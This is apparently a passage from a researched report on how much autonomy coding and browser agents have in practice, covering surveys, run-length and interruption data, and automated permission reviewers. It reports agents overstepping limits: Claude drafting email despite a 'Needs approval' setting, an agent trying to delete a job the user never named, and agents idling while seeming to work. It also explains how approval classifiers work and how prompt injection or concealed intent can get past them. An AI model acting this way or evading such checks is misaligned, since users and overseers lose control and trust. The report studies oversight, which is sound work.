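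Newer agents are also meant to stop at consequential steps. In a demonstration in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a browser agent waits for confirmation before buying something, applying a configuration and expanding a disk. The demonstration shows the intended behavior, but not how often the agent would fail to recognize such a step.

### How far production agents go before a person intervenes

Agents that organizations build for their own work have had less freedom than the browser agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted between July and October 2025, of people who build agents, and focuses on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

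The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had built agents that follow a workflow laid out in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom in how it completes each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with rigorous automated checks. The teams said they restricted their agents largely because they couldn't make them reliable enough otherwise.

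Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They recruited participants through Berkeley events, social media and professional contacts, and even a random sample of 60 would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68% figure. The number of steps is also a weak measure of authority, because an agent that takes eight steps to draft a summary and an agent that makes a payment on its eighth step both count as taking "at most ten".

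*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports similar results from more recent interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software engineering. It rates each company by its most advanced practice in production, on a scale from 0 (employees use AI tools on their own initiative) to 5 (agents monitor, repair and regenerate software themselves). Seven companies were at Level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as code review, and the highest-rated company was at Level 3, where several agents divide up a job under human direction.

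Every Level 2 company had people verify the agents' work, and one subject to safety regulation required two evaluators for code review. Four of the 12 companies had experimented with more advanced systems than they used in production. At one of the four, a group of agents could assess the safety risks of malfunctions. But safety work required documented limits on a tool's behavior, which the company couldn't establish because the system's output varied from run to run.

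The normal-technology thesis predicts this order, with experiments first and wider permission only after verification. But Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and at four of the large companies they spoke to only one person each, who may not have known what other departments were doing.

A 2026 survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), reported that people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises. This figure measures something different from Pan's 68%, which concerns how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. A company could let its agent take a hundred steps without stopping and still verify every decision afterwards.

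Pan's survey closed in October 2025 and the 12-company study appeared in May 2026, so this evidence doesn't show what organizations did with the much stronger models released in late 2026.

### Stated and actual levels

Most of these levels come from documentation or from what people told researchers. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not run experiments on the agents. They invited the companies to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

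Hands-on tests have found that agents don't always behave as their settings suggest. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's record of the request was tagged `approvalRequired: false`, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Users couldn't turn this behavior off without blocking the tool. An unwanted draft does little harm, but anyone rating Claude's autonomy from its settings page would have assumed that a person approved the action.

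ChatGPT's approval rules depended on the mode. In chat mode, it asked before every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. The Index had reported, from documentation, that ChatGPT Agent required approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. Both accounts may be accurate because they concern different actions several months apart, but someone who had read only about the checkout rule could easily expect the agent to ask before opening their email. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the software behind any of the five products, all of which change often.

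Users are not always a reliable source either. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a November study of eleven teams at one software organization, ten respondents answered a question about whether their agent could act and under what control. One said it acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it couldn't act, and four were unsure. On a different form, 32 of 33 respondents reported that their agent could do at least one thing such as editing files or running commands. Those answers show that nearly all the agents could act, but not who controlled them.

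Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose checking a claimed autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help from a user, and is rated Level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it falls short, the user adds approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. An outside body could use the results to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. However, the test measures how much help an agent needs, so an error-prone agent would get a low level even if its owner lets it run unattended.

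The financial-services profile uses the deployment's own records as evidence. It has five tiers, T0 to T4, adapted partly from the levels of driving automation. At T2, the agent carries out a multi-step task, and a person approves every material action. A loan agent at this tier might check an applicant's income and credit history, then pause for approval before each change to the bank's records. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

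Under *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, a bank's deployment needs more than an approval step in its software to qualify as T2. The draft also considers how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposed actions. If the log shows that they accept proposals reflexively, the deployment counts as T3, whatever its settings. Such a deployment may be riskier than a T4 agent because it depends on a person who may have stopped paying attention. The T4 agent acts without approval at the time, but it has software that blocks actions outside its limits and a tested way to stop safely.

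These three measures can reveal a reviewer who approves everything within a second, but they are harder to interpret when the reviewer seems to be doing some work. Suppose the loan agent proposes 1,000 changes in a month and the reviewer correctly rejects ten, a rejection rate of 1%. If twelve of the proposals were wrong, the reviewer caught most of the errors, but if 200 were wrong, the reviewer missed 95% of them. To tell these cases apart, the bank needs to know how many proposals were wrong, so the draft also suggests planting incorrect proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches.

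An accurate autonomy level can go out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its level permanently. A company that follows this advice would need to record each change of level and the evidence for it.

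## How often, and after how long, do people step in while agents work?

Usage logs, unlike manuals and settings pages, can show how long an agent works before it stops and how often a person stops it. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which draws on two sources.

The data come from two sources. The first is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see when the user approved an action or interrupted, but this is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, which reached Anthropic through its public API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. These calls come from thousands of customers in many industries, but Anthropic can't link them into sessions or tell whether someone at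 the customer's company checked the result. Privacy constraints also kept the researchers from reading the underlying records, so they could check Claude's classifications only against internal data.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic times each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January.

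The 99.9th percentile can move this much without the median moving because it depends on so few turns. In a set of 10,000 turns, it is roughly the length of the tenth longest. If a few enthusiasts start ten more turns of an hour each, the 99.9th percentile rises to at least an hour, while the median hardly changes. Anthropic thinks something like this happened as experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, while cautious newcomers kept joining, which kept the typical turn short.

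New users can also lower the 99.9th percentile, even if nobody shortens a run. Suppose ten of the 10,000 turns last over 45 minutes and another ten last between 30 and 45. If new users add 10,000 short turns, the 99.9th percentile becomes the length of the twentieth longest turn, and it drops from about 45 minutes to about 30. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic offers this as one reason for the fall, and also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

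### Other reasons for a long or short run

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because technical improvements can shorten it. A fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model generates output 2.5 times faster than the standard version. Claude Code can also split work among subagents, helper agents that run in parallel, so four of them can do 40 minutes of work in ten. Both features shorten the turn even if the user has delegated just as much.

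Time spent waiting makes agents' runs longer. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a 14.6-hour overnight run in which Claude Code agents built eleven features for an iPhone app, one at a time. The model was working for only 26% of the run. A model 2.5 times as fast would have shortened the run by only about 16%, because tests, builds and idle periods would have taken just as long. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which logged 43 developers' use of Claude Code and Codex, found a similar pattern. Tools took about 60% of the time that agents spent on requests, and the 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute accounted for 85% of tool time.

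Agents do hardly any work during some long runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code use at companies, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another agent ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output.

How long an agent runs can also depend on how long the user asks it to work and on which model receives the request. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for a stated period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in only 4%. When the researchers asked for sixteen times as long on the same task, Astra ran about twelve times as long and Fable about twice as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could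 classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep, so matching the requested time didn't always mean working for all of it.

A product update can also lengthen runs. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a release of July 1, 2026 that let the agent continue if the user hadn't answered its question within 60 seconds. A question ends a turn under Anthropic's definition, so an agent that asks and then proceeds by itself could merge what used to be two short turns into one long one, even if the user was only away from the keyboard.

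Runs are harder still to count when one agent directs another. In Blahunka's setup, a manager agent approved the plan for each feature and merged the code after two AI reviewers had checked it. The work was a single 14.6-hour run if only human input ends a run and Blahunka typed nothing overnight, but a series of much shorter runs if the manager's messages also count as input.

### Run lengths in other data

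Anthropic doesn't appear to have updated its figures for turn length, auto-approval or interruptions since February 2026. Its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which runs to April 2026, is mainly about how well people without coding experience can direct an agent. Other researchers have measured similar things. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) draws on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, and it analyzes the Claude Code sessions separately so that readers can compare them with Anthropic's.

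| Source | Users and period | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code use, October 2025 to January 2026 | 45 seconds | not stated | under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code at companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, open-source developers, January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | not stated | 55 minutes |
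| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | not stated |

A typical run lasts a minute or less in all four datasets. Jellyfish's median is less informative than the others because its formula adds a minute to every turn, so it can't be any shorter. The longest runs vary much more, and the methods differ too much for these numbers to be combined into a trend. Jellyfish includes idle gaps. Baumann and colleagues miss sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work, since those logs never reach the public repository, and about 16% of their sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

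Changes within a single dataset are easier to interpret. Jellyfish found that the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. For the newer Opus 4.7, it started lower in mid-March, spiked above 150 minutes as people adopted the model, and settled near 90 by late April. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the median was stable from January to September 2026, while the tail fluctuated. If the near-doubling that Anthropic saw in three months had continued, the longest runs would have reached about three hours by July, but neither dataset shows sustained growth on that scale.

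Users may have handed over more work by running more agents at once, which turn length doesn't capture. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex data, found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. It also found that within OpenAI, the median worker's Codex runtime was 2.5 hours a day in June 2026, while the 99th percentile was 71 hours, up 88% since April. Reaching 71 hours in a day requires about three agents running around the clock, or more agents running for part of the day.

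People still start most sessions of GitHub's cloud coding agent, according to *AgentLogs* (2026), which covers sessions up to September 2026. Failed automated workflows and security, quality or coverage alerts triggered about 2% of them. Another 11% came through GitHub's programming interface, chat or outside services, where a person may or may not have made the request. Nearly all the rest began with an action such as a comment, a typed prompt or an assigned issue.

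### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its data that there is a significant deployment overhang. If better models were the only cause of longer runs, it argues, turn length should have jumped with each release. It rose smoothly instead, which suggests that people were gradually making use of abilities existing models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

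The smooth rise is weak evidence because a better model could also produce a gradual increase. The published curve is a seven-day average, and users don't all switch to a new model on the same day. The newsletter Latent Space described the same chart as dipping when the user base doubled, then rebounding with the release of Opus 4.6. The spike in Jellyfish's data after Opus 4.7 also suggests that new models matter.

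The staff figures show that success rose while interventions fell, as the normal-technology thesis would predict if people supervised the agent less as it proved reliable. Whether there is a gap between what models can handle and what people allow is a separate question, and answering it requires measuring both.

Anthropic cites METR, a research organization that estimates how difficult a task AI systems can complete. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, so the sevenfold gap between them may not reflect unused ability. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the Claude Code figure is the time the agent took. An agent working at the limit of the ability METR measured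 might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, well under 42. Conversely, an agent could take an hour on a task that a person would finish in ten minutes, if it spent most of that hour waiting for tests.

The time a person would need to do a piece of work without AI can differ greatly from the time it takes with AI. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI judges estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to write the code merged by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

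A fairer test of the overhang would compare METR's estimates with the human time needed for the tasks people delegate. OpenAI has published some of this data. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 70.2% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues found that the share who had delegated at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. However, both figures count users who delegated a long task at least once, and those users may still give the agent five-minute tasks the rest of the time.

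Even this comparison would depend on how much failure people will accept. METR's headline figure allows a 50% failure rate, and few employers would leave an agent unattended if it failed that often. A stricter standard would give a shorter task length and a smaller overhang. Baumann and colleagues found that developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and that only 59% of the code agents wrote remained in what the developers committed. Those results suggest the developers had good reason to keep their agents on short tasks. Some overhang is still plausible, especially where work is easy to check, but nobody has measured how large it is.

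### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As Claude Code users gain experience, they auto-approve its actions more often but also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

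Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. Newer users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people eventually changing a setting they never liked.

Users with many sessions may also differ from users with few. The curves include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to auto-approve from their first week. If so, the rise partly reflects lighter users dropping out of the data rather than people changing their behavior. Following the same users over time would separate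 these effects.

Interruptions were steadier in Baumann and colleagues' data, at 4.5% of Claude Code turns with no clear trend between January and September 2026, even as developers handed over far more of the coding. Over roughly the same period, the share of sessions across all agents in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace approval prompts by default on several plans, which will make later auto-approve rates harder to compare with Anthropic's earlier ones.

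Agents can also stop themselves. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, which it did in about 3% of turns. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. Their example of a clarification is a call to a dedicated question tool, and a count of those calls would miss questions that the agent types at the end of its answer.

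### Less human involvement in complex tasks

Anthropic's API sample covers a wider range of work. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or autonomously searching for unknown security flaws.

Ideally, human involvement would be more common on complex tasks, where an agent has more ways to go wrong. Anthropic gives two likely explanations for why it is less common. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow more independence. Classification errors could also contribute to the gap, because Claude sometimes counted text that a person had written, such as a message that an automated system was moderating, as human involvement. If that error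 is more common on simple tasks, the true gap is smaller than 20 points.

About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Anthropic had Claude score calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and some that did were probably security tests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. The method drops any group with too few customers, so a dangerous use by one or two companies would not appear.

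### Active monitoring or less attention?

Anthropic says the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring" by experienced users. But these users may instead be paying less attention and interrupting only when a problem is hard to miss. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That figure is consistent with both explanations, because a user who is watching closely has no reason to interrupt an agent that is doing well.

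The two averages don't show that the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. In a group of 100 experienced users with equal amounts of work, 40 could auto-approve everything and never interrupt, while the other 60 approve each action by hand and interrupt 15% of their turns. The group would then auto-approve 40% of its sessions and interrupt 9% of its turns, as in Anthropic's data, even though nobody had moved from approving to monitoring. Anthropic could test this by publishing the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions.

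A rate per turn also doesn't account for how long the turns are. If new users' turns average one minute and they interrupt 5% of them, they step in once every 20 minutes of agent work. If experienced users' turns average three minutes and they interrupt 9%, they step in about once every 33 minutes. With these illustrative lengths, the agent works longer between interruptions for experienced users, even though their rate per turn is nearly twice as high.

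Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. According to Claude's classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they correct Claude or give it something it lacked in about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues also found that 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just after the agent had presented a plan, before it changed any code. Rejecting a plan is useful supervision that users can provide without watching the agent work.

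Agents are harder to watch when several run at once. Participants in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run coding agents in parallel, kept track by turning their heads, clicking between windows and watching for a spinner to stop. They most consistently missed questions and errors, the signals that needed immediate attention, and periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

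Jellyfish reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Much of this gap comes from how Jellyfish defines supervision, not from people paying less attention. It measures the share of a turn's time in which a person is actively involved, so one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn. A user who silently watches the whole run counts as absent, and the data don't show whether a message interrupted the agent or added context.

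Intervention counts alone don't show why people step in more or less often. Anthropic treats fewer interventions among its staff as a sign of growing autonomy, and more interruptions among its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be correct, but confirming them requires other evidence. *Wink* (2026) had more evidence for its interpretation. In a live A/B test of a system that automatically corrects a misbehaving coding agent, engineers with the system intervened 4.2% less often per session than those without it. The share of tool calls that failed also fell, from 5.29% to 5.07%. Because the two groups worked at the same time and failures were counted separately from interventions, it is more likely that the agent needed less help than that the engineers had stopped checking its work.

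Developers in Baumann and colleagues' data objected to the agent's result about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent, which suggests that many check its work after it stops. Zhu and colleagues' timings fit this. Half of the gaps before a user's next message lasted less than about a minute and a half, so the user was often nearby, though one gap in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. Checking between turns is reasonable for code that nobody has merged yet, but much less so for payments or deletions.

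More detailed measures would help distinguish monitoring from inattention. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records where in a run people take over, how many steps they take compared with the agent, and how often they hand control back. Someone who steps in early, makes a small correction and lets the agent continue has probably been following along, while someone who takes over near the end and finishes the job by hand may have only just looked. Mistakes that nobody noticed don't show up in either pattern.

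## What changed when software began to approve agents' actions?

Until the spring of 2026, when an action needed permission, Claude Code and Codex had to ask the user, unless the user had already allowed that kind of action or switched the checks off. Anthropic and OpenAI then each added an automated reviewer to decide in the user's place. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, as a research preview on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later. Since then, people may approve fewer actions because they are asked less often, rather than because they trust agents more or pay less attention.

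### How the automated reviewers work

In Codex, the reviewer checks actions that the sandbox doesn't already allow. Requests to edit a file outside the permitted folders, reach a blocked network address, open a new website or run a command with wider permissions go to the reviewer instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

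The reviewer reads a condensed record of the session, including the user's messages, Codex's tool calls and their output, but not Codex's private reasoning. It then weighs what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects of the action. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Trębacz and colleagues say they gave this job to a separate agent because an agent optimized to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval rule as an obstacle.

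Claude Code instead sorts actions by kind, following an order set out in Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It first applies any rules the user has written. After that, most file reads and most edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a resulting limitation. If Claude tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up.

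The classifier has to determine whether the user authorized the specific action. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the job could have belonged to somebody else. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier is meant to block a few actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

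A denial doesn't normally stop the work in Codex or Claude Code. The agent is told to find a safer approach without working around the block, and if there isn't one, it can ask the user. Repeated denials return control to the user. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes auto mode once the user approves an action.

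When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit. By November, its documentation said that Claude skips the blocked action and keeps working.

Users can still keep some decisions for themselves. In Claude Code, they can write a rule that always asks for their approval before running certain commands, such as those beginning `git push`. Anthropic warns that the rule won't match the same command written another way. Users can also tell Claude "don't push", which the classifier treats as a reason to block, but that instruction can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

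In Codex, a user can select an action that the software reviewer denied and approve it for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A count of human approvals wouldn't show that the software had overruled one of them.

### What users had already allowed

Many people had given up control over individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

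The 25% refers to sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it, while the 62% includes anyone who has ever clicked "don't ask again", even once and for a harmless command such as running a project's tests.

Many of the standing rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that could permit nearly anything, while in the second, about 24% of active users had such a rule. Either way, a session in manual mode could contain many commands that nobody had looked at.

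Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a single test command, still apply. The effect of auto mode therefore depends on how someone worked before:

| Earlier practice | Actions a person approves | Actions a person or an AI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approved each request by hand | Far fewer | About the same number, mostly by AI |
| Used manual mode with broad standing rules | Somewhat fewer | More, because auto mode suspends the rules |
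| Bypassed all checks | Slightly more, after repeated blocks | Many more |

In March, Anthropic's engineers said auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and called it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action by hand. Five months later, Anthropic made it the default for people who hadn't chosen a mode, including any who had been approving actions carefully.

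### The change of default

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode becomes available as a research preview |
| July 10 | It becomes generally available in Claude Code |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces that it will become the default |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| By early October | A new version of Claude Code extends the default to every plan, including Enterprise |
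| Late October | Anthropic begins making it the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

In *PSA*, Hall (2026) confirmed on August 14 that the first change had taken effect. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers at that point to give their administrators time to review it. The later extension applies to Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their organizations' default in its other apps.

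The auto mode default has several exceptions. Administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Non-interactive runs also start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless a rule or program approves it. Users who had already set their own default kept it, although Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Users who had set Claude Code to bypass all checks could therefore keep that setting, even though auto mode would have added more checking for them than for other users.

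Automatic approval also extends beyond coding. Claude can operate a user's browser from a side panel in Chrome, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists automatic approval as the default when the panel runs as a session of Cowork, its agent for general office work. In every mode, Claude must still get the user's permission before granting authorizations or entering sensitive information into a website. Anthropic advises users to watch closely when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

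OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the same change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described Auto-review as something users turn on. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that in August users could still turn it on for a session with the option `--approve-for-me`. It is unclear whether other vendors have changed their defaults.

Anthropic's rollout partly fits the normal-technology thesis. The company started with a preview, tested the reviewer, and gave large organizations more time. But Anthropic decided when the evidence was good enough, while its customers would bear most of the losses from a mistake. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to go ahead. It reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may be because more productive programmers adopted it sooner, but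 any real gain would add to the pressure that the bottleneck argument predicts.

### Is an automated reviewer safer?

Anthropic compared auto mode with how people respond to approval prompts. In one experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only sessions from users who had agreed to let it use their data.

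An AI model graded each flagged session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the manual sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

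This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but it doesn't include the rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions and the safety system flags 1,000 in each. At the published rates, there would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 24 harmful auto mode sessions. If the system instead flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 would be harmful, more than in manual mode. Auto mode would have a higher overall rate of harm if the system flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode or the number of sessions it compared.

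People also chose which mode to use. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, so its early users may have had different skills or done different kinds of work. The figures don't show whether a person approved the harmful actions in the manual sessions. Some of those actions may have run under a broad standing rule. If so, part of the gap comes from those rules rather than from careless approvals.

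Anthropic's March tests measured the classifier directly. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reviews those flags. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed.

In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the share that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

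Later tests used deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode could add very little protection in that test.

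The reviewer made a bigger difference in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

OpenAI's own tests, from April, used synthetic cases because really dangerous actions are rare in its internal data. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions, although it considered many of the missed cases minor. OpenAI didn't publish a catch rate for people reviewing the same cases, so the results don't show whether Auto-review is safer than manual approval.

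Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving a command. It also can't detect harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless. Anthropic likewise says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

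### What a new default does to the figures

A vendor can change the human-approval rate without anyone's trust in agents changing. Suppose that of every 100 sessions, 25 start with checks bypassed (as in June), 15 start in auto mode because the user chose it, and 60 start in the vendor's default mode. If the vendor changes the default from manual to auto, the share of sessions that start with a person approving actions falls from 60% to zero once everyone has updated. The drop would look like users handing over control, even though none of them had decided to.

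Some users may not know that the default has changed. Claude Code shows a message the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default, but *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026), a post from late November, says almost nobody noticed the change, though this is one developer's impression. When people keep a default they never chose, we learn little about how much they trust the agent. Better evidence would be which modes people set for themselves and what share return to manual mode after the change.

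The new default, auto mode, also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This should make turns longer and questions rarer, so researchers can't directly compare later figures with those Anthropic collected before February 2026.

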